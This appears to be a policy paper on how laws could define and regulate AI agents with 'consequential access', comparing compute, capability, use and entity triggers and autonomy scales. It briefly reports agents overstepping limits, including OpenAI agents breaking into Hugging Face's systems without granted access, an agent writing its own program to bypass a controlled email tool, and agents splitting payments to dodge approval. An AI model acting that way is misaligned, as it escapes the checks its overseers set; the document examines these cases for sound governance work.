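Regulators adopted compute thresholds for good reasons. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains that computing power has worked as a proxy for capability because officials can measure it, detect it and restrict access to it, and because few companies make the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that capability tests miss failures nobody has thought to test for, and that a compute threshold can apply before a dangerous ability appears.

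According to *The Closing Window* (2026), thresholds on training compute work only if training an advanced AI model takes a large cluster of chips that governments can monitor, and if models below the threshold are not dangerous. Developers may undermine the first condition by spreading training across many small clusters. They can undermine the second by using more inference compute, the computation a model uses each time it works on a task, to let the model reason for longer or attempt a problem many times.

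Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for the trade-off:

effective training compute, in powers of ten = actual training compute + 0.7 × added inference compute

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ operations and then runs it with 10,000 (10⁴) times the usual inference compute. The extra inference is worth 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 powers of ten of training compute, so the model performs roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ operations. The studies Ord draws on put the multiplier between 0.5 and 1, which gives a range of 10²⁶ to 10²⁸. Even the low end exceeds the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, although the developer used only a tenth of that amount in training.

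The rule is rough because it extends a relationship that researchers measured over small changes. Ord says many techniques stop helping after a certain point, but he notes that OpenAI had already shown o3 using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model, without reaching a plateau.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) names two ways around a threshold besides longer reasoning: software that gives a modest model tools and memory, and compression that fits a capable model onto consumer hardware. The first is closely related to access-based rules, because connecting a model to tools can increase its power without increasing its training compute.

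Legislators also have to decide what counts as training. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) ask whether a developer should count the compute it used to generate training data, or count a failed run twice after restarting it. The answers matter more as training methods change. If developers use their extra inference compute to produce data for the next model, as Ord thinks they might, large training runs could resume and compute thresholds could regain some value.

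One possible fix is to count the compute used for inference as well. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that cloud companies could track customers who use very large amounts of inference compute, but warns that this would be more intrusive because the companies would need to learn something about what the compute was for. Ord objects that such a threshold would depend on how someone uses a model, whereas compute thresholds were meant to identify dangerous models in advance.

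The same objection applies to access-based rules, which also depend on how someone has set a system up and require companies to disclose details of their operations. But access has the practical advantage of changing less often than the amount of inference, which can vary with every question. A payment credential, for example, usually stays in place until someone revokes it, so a company's notice describing it remains accurate for a while.

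Ansari would keep compute thresholds as a first screen for models that deserve a closer look. That seems right, because a compute threshold can apply when there is no access to report.

### Catching a dangerous model early

Capability thresholds apply to the model itself, before anyone connects it to a payment account or a shell. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have safety policies that use such thresholds. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains that these policies require stronger security and limits on deployment when a model crosses a threshold, but contain little about who downstream may obtain the capability.

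Early action matters most when the developer could lose control of the model. If a thief steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them, anyone with a copy can attach any tool, and regulators would have to enforce a rule about tools against all of those people. Access-based rules also assume that someone grants the access. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without being given access, so an accurate list of their permissions would not have included those systems. A test of the agents' hacking ability would have been a better warning.

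Capability thresholds have their own weaknesses. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a law triggered by dangerous properties would reward developers for not looking for them. They add that these properties may emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. A threshold high enough to single out models that could help with a catastrophe would also miss the accidents likely to happen at the wholesaler. A model far below that threshold could still pay a fraudulent supplier if System C's permissions allowed it to.

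A supporter of capability thresholds could fairly reply that fraud and deleted databases, though costly, are a different kind of problem, because companies can insure against them and courts already handle disputes over them. On this view, scarce government expertise should go to the few models that could do irreparable harm.

Sharkey and colleagues would increase scrutiny as either a system's capability or its affordances increase, which implies that the same shell deserves more scrutiny when a stronger model uses it. They would also require an audit before a developer widened a system's access or released it to more people, and they want developers to release systems in stages, starting with trusted testers. Their framework concerns catastrophic risks from the most advanced systems, so it doesn't imply that the wholesaler should commission an audit whenever it raises a payment limit.

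### Rules for particular uses

Suppose the wholesaler's personnel department starts pasting job applications into System A for summaries. The system still has no tools, and a manager still decides whom to interview, but a summary that leaves out someone's qualifications could keep that person from getting a job. An access-based rule would not cover this use, but a rule about AI in hiring could, just as rules on medicine and credit protect patients and borrowers whatever software a hospital or bank uses. Regulators in those fields already know how to recognize harm and whom to hold responsible.

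Rules based on use are weaker when an agent does many jobs or an unusual one. The EU's AI Act places most of its obligations on high-risk systems, which are mainly safety components of regulated products and systems meant for eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that most agents meet the Act's definition of an AI system but are not necessarily high-risk. System C's server maintenance and purchasing would probably fall outside the listed areas, however much money it could move. The Act also rests on the assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment.

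Gardhouse and colleagues begin with a small example of such an agent. Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine, and the agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. Nobody would list vending machines as a high-risk use. The losses stayed small because the business was small, and the same failures would have cost far more if the agent had controlled a larger account.

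Ball and Ramakrishnan make the opposite complaint, that rules on use can cover too much. They discuss Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affected people's access to services and opportunities. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Access-based rules could also cover too much if legislators defined "consequential" as loosely as the Texas bill defined "decision".

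The two approaches combine well. Stix and colleagues treat a system's setting and purpose as one factor and its affordances and permissions as two more, so shell access on a power company's network would receive closer attention than shell access on a wholesaler's. Chan and colleagues suggest that society might agree to bar systems above a certain level of agency from fields such as energy, finance, health care, criminal justice or the military. They also consider limits on compute, which could slow the development of such systems and give people time to prepare.

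The idea of limiting a rule according to what a system does without human help predates today's agents. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) proposed physical interaction and automated decision-making as possible criteria, and noted that the EU's data protection law already used automated decision-making. A test for automated decisions would exclude System A in the hiring example, because a manager makes the final choice. This exclusion is a reason to keep separate rules for hiring.

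### Rules for large AI companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies that develop the most advanced AI. Their illustrative wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Regulators could look at everything the company does, including how it guards its research secrets, screens its staff and uses its own unreleased models.

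This approach avoids some difficult definitional questions, such as when a modified model counts as a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan would require a covered company to disclose regularly whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its systems, and to report important decisions made between disclosures. A company might try to avoid coverage by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and bank regulators already have tests for common control, and so few firms work at the frontier that the attempt would be obvious.

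The wholesaler will never spend $1 billion on AI research, so the law would not apply directly to any of its systems. The law could make the model developer more careful, but it wouldn't require the wholesaler to limit System C's payments. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their trigger would leave gaps if dangerous capabilities spread to cheaper models, and say they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier. They would reply that their proposal concerns new risks from the most advanced AI, not an ordinary firm's purchasing agent.

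Still, part of their reasoning supports duties on deployers too. They compare AI to banking, where a failure in a firm's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. They contrast it with drugs, which don't usually become riskier because of something the maker does after shipping them. They also argue that safety is often a property of the systems and processes around a model. For System C, the wholesaler controls many of those, including the approval settings.

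How much this matters depends on who will run most agents. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the most widely used systems to come mainly from frontier companies or firms working on their behalf. If they are right, a law covering those companies would reach a large share of agents through a handful of firms. But it would miss many of the people who decide what agents can do if most businesses assemble their own, as the wholesaler did.

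They would make the company the main trigger for regulation but keep a smaller role for rules on models and uses. They also consider mixed triggers, such as regulating everything done by a developer that has trained at least one model with 10²⁶ operations.

### Harm without tools

A chatbot that explained how to make a biological weapon could contribute to mass murder without sending an email or running any code. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) notes that chatbots often cause harm through people who act on their answers, whereas agents can cause it directly, for example by hacking websites. Access-based rules are designed to address the harm that AI systems cause directly.

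These duties could also miss harm that builds up from small actions. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the US, though no single price would look serious or irreversible. They also discuss recommendation systems that learn to maximise engagement over long periods, which gives them an incentive to change what users want or believe. They acknowledge that the evidence on many of social media's suspected harms is mixed.

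The usual defence of access-based rules is that a system's words cause harm only if a person acts on them. That person can refuse, may need materials that are hard to get, and can go to prison. This argument works reasonably well for one user and one piece of bad advice, but it is much weaker for a system with millions of users, because only a few of them need to act on dangerous instructions.

Sharkey and colleagues count the number of people a system reaches as an affordance. In their example, a model that can explain how to build biological weapons becomes far more dangerous when its developer publishes the weights. A statute that adopted their broad meaning of access could cover persuasion and dangerous information. But it would also cover every popular chatbot, and regulators would lose the simple distinction between systems that can act and systems that can't. Capability tests and limits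 on release are better suited to the dangers of persuasion and harmful information.

System B falls between the two. As long as an employee has to press "send" on every draft, they can stop a misleading message. If the wholesaler removed that step, the assistant could write to thousands of strangers, and its ability to persuade would matter much more. An access-based rule could treat unsupervised messages to outsiders as consequential without applying to everything a chatbot writes.

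### Combining the triggers

The triggers place duties on different companies, and each leaves a different gap:

| Trigger | Who has the duties | The wholesaler's systems | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Deployer and agent builder | Covers C, excludes A; B depends on the definition | Dangerous information; models that nobody has connected yet |
| Compute | Model developer | Treats all three alike | Small models with powerful tools or heavy inference |
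| Capability | Model developer | Treats all three alike if testers examine only the model | Accidents involving weaker models; dangers the tests miss |
| Use | Developer, deployer or both | Covers A if it summarises job applications; probably excludes C | Agents whose work falls outside the listed uses |
| Entity | Large AI developer | Covers none of them directly | Agents that smaller firms build and run |

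*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing a threshold that fits the policy's purpose, and replacing the metric itself if it stops working. Under that approach, a single AI law could use several triggers. A duty to protect model weights from theft could depend on capability or the developer's size, while a duty to limit credentials and keep logs could depend on access.

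Whether a law required both conditions or either one would matter as much as the choice of triggers. Requiring both consequential access and a model above a compute threshold would spare regulators many minor notices, but the wholesaler could then rebuild System C on a small model, keep the same shell and payment account, and owe no notice. If either condition were enough, System C would stay covered, but the law would also apply to large models that had no tools. Legislators could avoid both results by attaching separate duties to each condition, making the model developer responsible for tests and security and the wholesaler responsible for what it let the agent do.

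## How could a law define consequential access?

The wholesaler needs to know whether the law requires a notice before it switches System C on. It can't commission a study every time, so a legal definition of consequential access has to rest on facts a company can check about its own systems. The definition also has to still apply if a company renames a tool or splits a job in two. EU law has no ready-made definition. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the AI Act never defines "agent", and its definition of an AI system allows for "varying levels of autonomy", which covers both software that asks a person to confirm every action and software that never asks. A narrower definition could list actions, grade a system's autonomy and access, set a limit on how many actions it takes in a row, or score several properties together.

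### A list of actions

The shortest definition would list the actions that count, such as making payments, running code on live systems and controlling equipment. The Autonomy Passport uses such a list. The law would then cover System C, which makes payments and runs code, but not System A, which does nothing on the list. It would cover System B, the email assistant, only if the list included sending messages to outsiders.

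A company can check its tools against a list of actions in an afternoon, without testing the model. But a list that names only types of action treats a $5 order for stamps the same as a $2 million transfer, and code run in a sealed sandbox the same as code run on a live server. Drafters could address this by copying the software that companies already use to control agents. Ansari describes how that software can specify which actions an agent may take, under what conditions, and with what limits on the inputs. A statute written the same way might cover "payments above $1,000 to a recipient the company has not approved in advance".

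Any amount set in a definition gives people a reason to stay just below it. System C needs approval only for payments above $500, so it could pay a $2,000 invoice in four instalments without consulting anyone. Its weekly limit of $10,000 would allow twenty $500 payments. It might split payments without intending to deceive, because approval takes time and smaller payments go through. A money threshold therefore needs to cover the total paid over a day or a week as well as the amount of each payment.

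The list should also name effects, because the same effect can come from many tools. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counts the systems an agent can communicate with as part of its action space. System C's action space would therefore include the customer database, although none of the agent's listed tools has "database" in its name.

### Levels of autonomy and access

Feng, McDonald and Zhang's five levels of autonomy describe what is left for the user to do. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) add five levels of agency, by which they mean what a system can perceive and affect. The table shows the two scales side by side, but a system at any level of autonomy can have any level of agency.

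| Level | Autonomy: the user's role | Agency: what the system can touch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: plans the work and asks for help with parts of it | Only the material someone gives it |
| 2 | Collaborator: shares the planning and can take over at any time | Safe local tools, such as a program that checks a form |
| 3 | Consultant: gives feedback while the agent plans and acts | Outside sources, which it can read but not change |
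| 4 | Approver: resolves problems and signs off consequential actions | Changes that are cheap to undo, such as drafts |
| 5 | Observer: can watch the agent or shut it off | Changes that are costly to undo, such as payments and final filings |

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level on the autonomy scale at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. The developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a written argument with evidence that the agent stays at or below the level claimed. The outside body, which could be a government institute, a non-profit or a company, would run its own private tests and then issue the certificate or ask for changes.

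Feng and colleagues propose testing an agent with a person or another AI system available to help. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it succeeds often enough, it is at Level 5. If it fails, the helper gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent reaches the required success rate. The amount of help it needed determines its level. One weakness is that the result depends on which tasks the testers choose. An agent that manages easy tasks alone but needs advice on hard ones would be certified at a higher level if tested only on the easy ones.

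A bigger problem with using autonomy as a legal threshold is that it doesn't measure a system's power to act. System A would be at Level 5 if it ran overnight with no one watching, even though it has no tools. Systems B and C could both get Level 4 certificates because a person signs off on some of what each does, even though System C can spend $500 at a time without asking. Level 4 also depends on the user approving "consequential actions", the term the law is trying to define. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have trouble telling which actions are consequential.

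They also give a reason not to rely too heavily on the difference between levels. Suppose a Level 5 agent can earn money by itself, while a Level 4 agent can do so only after its user clicks "approve". Companies might rate the Level 4 agent as much safer under their safety policies because it can't earn money alone. But if the user always clicks, the two agents carry similar risks.

Safin and Balta's scale is closer to what an access-based rule needs. It separates the top two levels by whether someone can undo an action at reasonable cost. A person's approval doesn't affect this, since a payment is just as hard to recover if a manager authorised it. Read-only access to a database puts a system at Level 3, and write access puts it at Level 4 or 5. A law that applied at Level 5 would cover System C and exclude System A, whether or not anyone supervised the overnight run.

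It can be hard to say which actions are reversible. In one of Safin and Balta's examples, a public body's agent sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the department responsible. They put this at Level 4, partly because the recipients can catch mistakes. That is reasonable inside one organisation, but if System B emails the wholesaler's price list to a competitor, nobody can take it back. The same email tool belongs at Level 4 or Level 5 depending on who receives the message, so a statute would have to specify whose ability to undo the action matters.

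A reversibility test gives companies a useful way to lower an agent's access level. Safin and Balta suggest holding the agent's changes as drafts until someone makes them final, which moves them from Level 5 to Level 4. If the wholesaler's payments went into a queue and the finance department released them each afternoon, System C could no longer make a payment that nobody could stop.

The two scales work better together. Safin and Balta think that a powerful system can be acceptable in a regulated setting if a person triggers each step, and that a system that only reads can be acceptable with almost no supervision. They consider highly autonomous systems that can take consequential actions the hardest to justify. This ordering is sensible, but it is based on reasoning about design and two public-sector examples, and they say that turning it into measurements needs further work.

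### A limit on consecutive actions

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take before a person steps in. The paper is about human extinction and irreversible global catastrophe, which are far more severe than the wholesaler's troubles. But such a limit would be easy to write into a statute, and Osogami explains the reasoning behind it in unusual detail.

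Like Ord, Osogami thinks training compute is a poor guide to agents that do much of their reasoning while in use, and adds that the usual thresholds have little scientific basis. Also counting inference compute wouldn't solve the problem, because researchers know less about how it translates into ability, and the relationship varies with the task and the method. It is also unclear where one run of an agent ends, since an agent can store the results of its reasoning and use them later. An agent that keeps learning can replace a long search with a single quick step, so it might later use very little compute on the same task.

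Another objection to a limit on inference compute is that many people can run the same agent at once. If the agent searches for solutions partly at random, more runs mean a better chance that one will find a dangerous shortcut. For example, if each run had a hypothetical 0.1% chance of finding one, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent runs would do so is about 63%, even though no single run would exceed the limit.

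Osogami would regulate what agents do, because nobody can observe the full state of the world in which an agent operates, but the agent's software can record every action it takes. In the simplest version of the rule, an agent may take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that every sequence of T − 1 actions carries very low risk. If regulators know that all nine-action sequences are very safe, for example, they can permit ten. Designers would first have to exclude any action that could cause a catastrophe by itself, such as launching a nuclear weapon. The remaining danger would come from long combinations of actions that each look harmless.

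In the mathematics behind the rule, g(z) is the danger of a sequence of actions z, and a sequence is acceptable if g(z) ≤ 0. Osogami assumes that the danger of two sequences never differs by more than the distance between them, measured here as the difference in length. If every nine-action sequence is "very low risk", meaning g(z) ≤ −1, adding one action can raise the danger to 0 at most, so every ten-action sequence is acceptable. The tenth action may use up the safety margin of one, so regulators would need new evidence about ten-action sequences before they could allow eleven. In Osogami's example, evidence about sequences of up to 1,000 actions supports a limit of 1,001.

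The assumption implies that two sequences of the same length are equally dangerous, because the distance between them is zero. Nine searches of a supplier's catalogue would be as risky as nine payments to a stranger. Osogami says that length is not a direct measure of risk and presents the rule as a baseline for further research, which could replace length with other measures of similarity. A law that used length alone would have the same flaw.

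Legislators would also have to decide which actions count. Osogami calls these the "designated subspace" and suggests including requests to other software and interactions with people or physical equipment, but excluding the individual words a model generates and its internal reasoning. If the law counted only changes outside the system, System A would score zero however many contracts it summarised. If the law counted only outgoing email, System B would take no autonomous actions as long as an employee pressed "send" each time. If the law also counted searches, System B could take a long sequence of autonomous actions to produce an ordinary reply.

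System C's actions are harder to count because one shell command can start a script that makes a thousand changes, which the law might treat as one action or a thousand. A limit on length also wouldn't stop an agent from deleting the customer database with its first command. Osogami's proposal might bar System C from deployment anyway, since the paper says that an agent is unfit for deployment if its action space is too open-ended for anyone to vouch for the individual actions. The wholesaler would then have to replace the shell with a fixed set of commands.

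Suppose it does so and leaves System C with 20 permitted actions, such as restarting a server, installing an update or ordering packing tape. To qualify for a limit of ten, it must show that every sequence of nine is very safe. The agent has 20 choices at each of nine steps:

20⁹ = 512,000,000,000, or about 5.1 × 10¹¹ sequences

At one test per second, trying them all would take about 16,000 years. Full testing would take even longer, because the wholesaler can order different amounts of tape from different suppliers, and the servers won't always be in the same condition when the agent starts.

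The wholesaler would have to rely on a sample. Suppose it runs the agent 10,000 times without a failure. If each run has a probability p of failing, the chance of that result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.03%. The wholesaler can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.03%, but at that rate a million runs would still produce about 300 failures. Lowering the limit to one failure in a million would take about three million runs without a failure.

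These figures also assume that the test runs are independent and resemble real use, an assumption that fails if an attacker chooses what the agent reads. A failure rate below 0.03% may be good enough for misdirected orders of packing tape, but it is far too high for the catastrophes that concern Osogami. Osogami expects and intends the need for evidence to slow the growth of autonomy.

The proposal would still give a regulator a useful form. A developer or deployer would submit three things:

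- **Action space:** the actions the agent may take by itself.
- **Autonomy limit:** the longest sequence allowed before a person intervenes, and how the company counts it.
- **Safety evidence:** records of past use, tests and other evaluations of shorter sequences.

An authority would review the filing and decide whether the company could deploy the agent. For System C, the filing might list the 20 actions, a limit of ten and the 10,000 trial runs. The list of actions would be valuable even if the authority ignored the rest, because a company that can't write one has learned something important about its agent. Osogami suggests that the agent could count its own actions and shut down at the limit, with legal penalties for companies that break the rules. Separate software would keep a more reliable count, since the agent could miscount as easily as it could make errors in its work.

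### Profiles and scores

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that an agent's risks depend on its environment, tools and permissions together, which suggests combining several measurements. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe agents by four properties, each on a scale from 0 to 5: autonomy, efficacy (how much an agent can affect its environment), the complexity of the goals it can pursue, and the range of tasks it can perform. Efficacy comes closest to consequential access. They derive it from how much control an agent has and where it acts:

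| Control over the environment | Simulated | Mediated by people | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

They give AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, an efficacy of 1 because it can affect only a board game. A Waymo self-driving car gets 4. ChatGPT-3.5 without tools gets 2, since its answers can influence what people do, and System A would presumably get the same score. A law that applied to systems scoring 2 or higher would therefore cover ordinary chatbots.

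System C is harder to place in the grid because a bank transfer fits neither a mediated environment, where an agent affects the outside world only through people, nor a physical one, where it handles tangible objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools a 3, noting that it acts mainly through people but can also send commands directly to other software, so System C might get a 3 or a 4. System B might score 2 if an employee sends each message and 3 if it sends them itself. A statute based on this grid would need another column for direct action on computers. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the grid only as initial guidance and suggest that accounting for speed, scale and reversibility could improve it.

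A legislature would also have to base one decision on four scores, and adding them up would be a mistake. ChatGPT-3.5 scores 2 for autonomy, 2 for efficacy, 3 for goal complexity and 3 for range. A simple script that pays every invoice it receives, without supervision, might score 5, 3, 1 and 1. Both total 10, but only the script could empty a bank account, since the chatbot can only make suggestions. A better rule would use efficacy to decide whether a system is covered and the other scores to decide how closely to supervise it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel support the second part, recommending more continuous monitoring for agents with more autonomy and more demanding checks for those with complex goals.

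In *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025), Cihon, Stein and colleagues tested a cheaper way to score agents: reading their code without running them. They studied applications built with AutoGen, a free software kit for making agents, and graded five features as lower, middle or higher. Two features concern impact: the actions an agent can take and the environment where it takes them. The other three concern oversight: how agents pass work to each other, when they consult a person, and what records they keep. Settings in the code often show the grade. For example, one setting turns code execution on or off, and another controls whether the agent consults a person always, only about when to stop, or never.

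This method would rank the wholesaler's systems sensibly on actions. System A would get the lower grade because it can only converse, System B the middle grade because it has a few ready-made tools, and System C the higher grade because it can run any code. When three researchers graded ten applications this way, eight got the higher grade for actions, and seven got it for rarely or never consulting a person.

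The researchers agreed fairly well overall, with a score of 0.64 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. But agreement on actions was only 0.30, the lowest of the five features. Cihon and colleagues explain that developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other kits, which makes it hard to see from the code what an agent can do. This is a problem if inspectors are to apply an access-based rule by reading code, since such a rule depends most on actions.

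Code also leaves out limits that other companies enforce. System C's $2,000 payment limit may exist only in the payment company's records, so an inspector who read only the agent's code would overestimate its power to make payments. The inspector would also miss the agent's access to the customer database, because the stored passwords that lead to it are on the wholesaler's servers. Cihon and colleagues present their study as a small pilot and list other things that can't be learned from code, including how an agent adapts once it is running.

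The study's most practical finding is that most developers kept AutoGen's default settings for human oversight, although one application, Composio, consistently changed the default that confined the agent's code to a protected environment. A regulator could therefore influence many agents, without assessing each one, by persuading a few makers of popular agent-building kits to choose cautious defaults.

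### Cases that break simple thresholds

#### A tool that contains other tools

A list that includes "sending email" but not "running code" would miss an agent that bypasses its company's controlled email tool by writing its own program to send email. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy give this example in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026). They consider the problem emerging because most business agents can't run code without constraints. Cihon and colleagues' sample looks very different, but it consisted of open-source projects aimed mainly at developers, so it is weak evidence about ordinary businesses.

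The safest legal answer is to presume that a browser or shell can take every action its credentials and connections permit, unless the company can show otherwise. System C's shell would count as full control of 14 servers. A shell in a sandbox with no passwords and no outside connection would count as almost no access. A regulator shouldn't accept the word "sandbox" alone, because the protected environment that AutoGen uses by default keeps an agent from altering the machine it runs on but still lets it reach the internet.

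A presumption also avoids arguments about which commands are dangerous. The wholesaler requires approval for commands that delete data, but a script can delete a file without an obvious delete command. A company that wanted a lighter duty would do better to remove the agent's permission to change the files than to promise to recognise every harmful command.

#### Harmless tools that combine

Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent that reads customer records and then emails a report to someone outside the company. Each action is permitted, but the sequence may leak confidential data. Ordinary access controls can block either action, but they usually can't allow both while forbidding the sequence, because they don't take account of what the agent did earlier.

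They propose software that estimates the chance that an agent's next action would break a policy, based on the agent's identity, its actions so far, the proposed action and the state of the organisation. Like Osogami, they would govern the sequence of actions, but they consider its content as well as its length. This is the better approach for a company that wants to control its agent from minute to minute. They present no experiments, though, and a company can't describe a sequence in a notice before it has happened.

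A statute can use a simpler test because it only has to cover which tools a system could combine. An agent with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs of tools, which a person could review in a day, compared with hundreds of billions of nine-action sequences. Grouping the tools would shorten the review further. The most important pair is access to confidential information and any way to send information out. System B has this pair because it can search an inbox and send mail, and System C has it if its servers can connect to the internet. Checking pairs would miss some dangers that need three or more tools, but it would catch the email leak that both OWASP and Kaptein and colleagues describe.

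#### Tasks split among agents

If the law limited System C to ten actions in a row, the wholesaler could divide a job among five agents with ten actions each. To prevent this, Osogami would count all the actions in a connected graph, which links each agent's work to the work it passes on. A graph of N actions would be acceptable once every graph of N − 1 was known to be very safe. A program that coordinates the agents could count the actions. Without one, the agents would have to report their actions to each other.

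Adding agents can also raise autonomy without anyone changing an approval setting. Safin and Balta treat handing a task to a second agent as a way to replace the person who used to do it, and add that mistakes then become harder to trace. Suppose System C once sent unusual invoices to a bookkeeper and now sends them to a bookkeeping agent. Its own tools and permissions have not changed, but no person sees the invoices any more.

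Kaptein and colleagues give a harder case from finance, where the law and a bank's own rules often separate advisers who know about a pending deal from traders. An AI agent on the advisory side reads about a deal and then asks an agent on the trading side for help. The answer may give the first agent a mixture of information it should never have had. Neither agent broke its own rules, so an assessment of either one alone would miss the problem.

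A statute that treats linked agents as one system could define them as linked if one gives another instructions, credentials or data. That would cover the bookkeeper and the bank. It wouldn't cover agents from different companies that affect each other by accident. For example, System C might order more tape because a supplier's pricing agent has cut the price, and the pricing agent might cut it again in response to the orders. Osogami has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance, and a notification rule probably can't solve the problem either, because neither company knows that it has anything to report.

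#### Tools that arrive later

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask when one agent becomes a different agent, since adding a tool can change its profile even if the model stays the same. They suggest regularly reassessing agents where people use them. Feng and colleagues would require a new certificate after a change to an agent's tools or environment, with a faster procedure for minor changes. Their example of a significant change is adding a tool that can alter a database.

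Users often make such changes themselves. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed 21 research papers and open-source systems and examined five commercial agents. Most of the commercial agents let users change permissions after granting them, but few of the research systems let users edit or revoke them. Users benefit from being able to take back access they regret giving.

A law could best define consequential access by what a system can do at the moment someone grants it access. Counting every tool that a user might connect would include almost every commercial assistant from the day it went on sale. But if the law counted only the tools present at release, a company could avoid the definition by selling a harmless assistant and letting customers connect their bank accounts later. A business that grants access can file its own notice. When a private person connects a savings account,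 the company that provides the agent should file the notice, since it usually runs the settings page where the change is made.

### What a workable definition would specify

No legislature has to choose a single approach from those above. A list of effects can settle which systems the law covers, with reversibility and combinations built into the items. The amounts in this sample are invented:

A system has consequential access if its tools, credentials and connections allow it, directly or through another system, to do any of the following:

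1. Pay, or commit someone to pay, more than $1,000 in a day.
2. Change or delete records or software that people rely on, unless the operator can restore them within a day from a copy the system can't reach.
3. Control equipment that could injure someone.
4. Read confidential information and send information outside the organisation.
5. Give itself or another system the ability to do any of these things.

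The statute would also classify a general-purpose tool by everything it can reach, treat agents that pass work to each other as one system, and apply the test whenever someone grants or widens access. The company would bear the burden of proof, since a regulator can't search its servers for forgotten passwords.

System A does none of these things, even if it runs all night. System C can pay well over $1,000 in a day. It might not meet the second item if the wholesaler can actually restore its database from backups within a day, because the agent has no login for them. That gives the wholesaler a reason to test its backups.

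System B falls under the fourth item, and so would a very large number of office assistants. Legislators could exempt a system if separate software holds every outgoing message until a person has read it. The wholesaler would then have to file a notice only if it let System B send messages without that review. But employees who approve dozens of drafts a day will stop reading them carefully, so the exemption is easier to defend for email, where most mistakes are small, than for large payments or changes to live systems. For those, human approval should reduce the safeguards a company must install but shouldn't exempt the system from the law.

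The number of consecutive actions and the level of autonomy also belong in those later duties. For instance, a regulator could require that a person check System C after a set number of purchases, without using that number to decide whether the wholesaler must file.

Legislators would do best to leave the amounts to an agency that can change them. A daily limit of $1,000 would cover many trivial purchasing agents at large companies, while a loss of that size could hurt a small shop. A limit based on a company's revenue would suit each business better but would not account for the customers and suppliers who may bear the loss. A fixed sum is also easier to check, because the wholesaler can compare it with the payment limit on System C's account.

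## How much consequential access do AI agents have today?

The best available evidence comes from two studies published in early 2026, though neither counted the agents themselves. Stein counted the tools that developers had published for agents to use, and found that tools for changing things, such as files or account balances, accounted for about two-thirds of use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents and classed fewer than one in a hundred as irreversible.

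### The tools on offer

Stein studied MCP servers, the small programs that offer tools to agents. Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and projects with no GitHub stars, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 discard anything that wasn't an MCP server with clearly described tools. That left 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026.

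Claude then sorted the tools using categories from a US government taxonomy. Perception tools read data, such as ticket listings. Reasoning tools, such as calculators, analyse something. Action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or transferring cryptocurrency. Claude also labelled each server narrow if it gave access to a limited environment, such as one company's service, or general if it gave access to the web or a whole computer.

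Stein estimated the stakes of each tool by matching it to a task and an occupation in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of jobs. O\*NET scores occupations by surveying workers about how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's reputation and money. Stein gave each tool the score of the occupation it seemed to support.

Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning labelled samples without seeing Claude's answers. They agreed with 81% of its perception, reasoning and action labels. The six who checked the narrow and general labels agreed with only 72%, and agreement after correcting for chance was 0.3 out of 1. This low agreement should worry legislators, because a rule that treats browsers and shells more strictly than other tools depends on the distinction between narrow and general.

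Stein estimated use from monthly downloads in NPM and PyPI, two public libraries of packaged code. Only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers had download figures. Stein counted each download as one use of every tool on the server, although a download shows only that someone installed the server, not that an agent called its tools. The figures leave out servers that run on remote machines and the ready-made connectors in chatbots such as Claude. Stein warns that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

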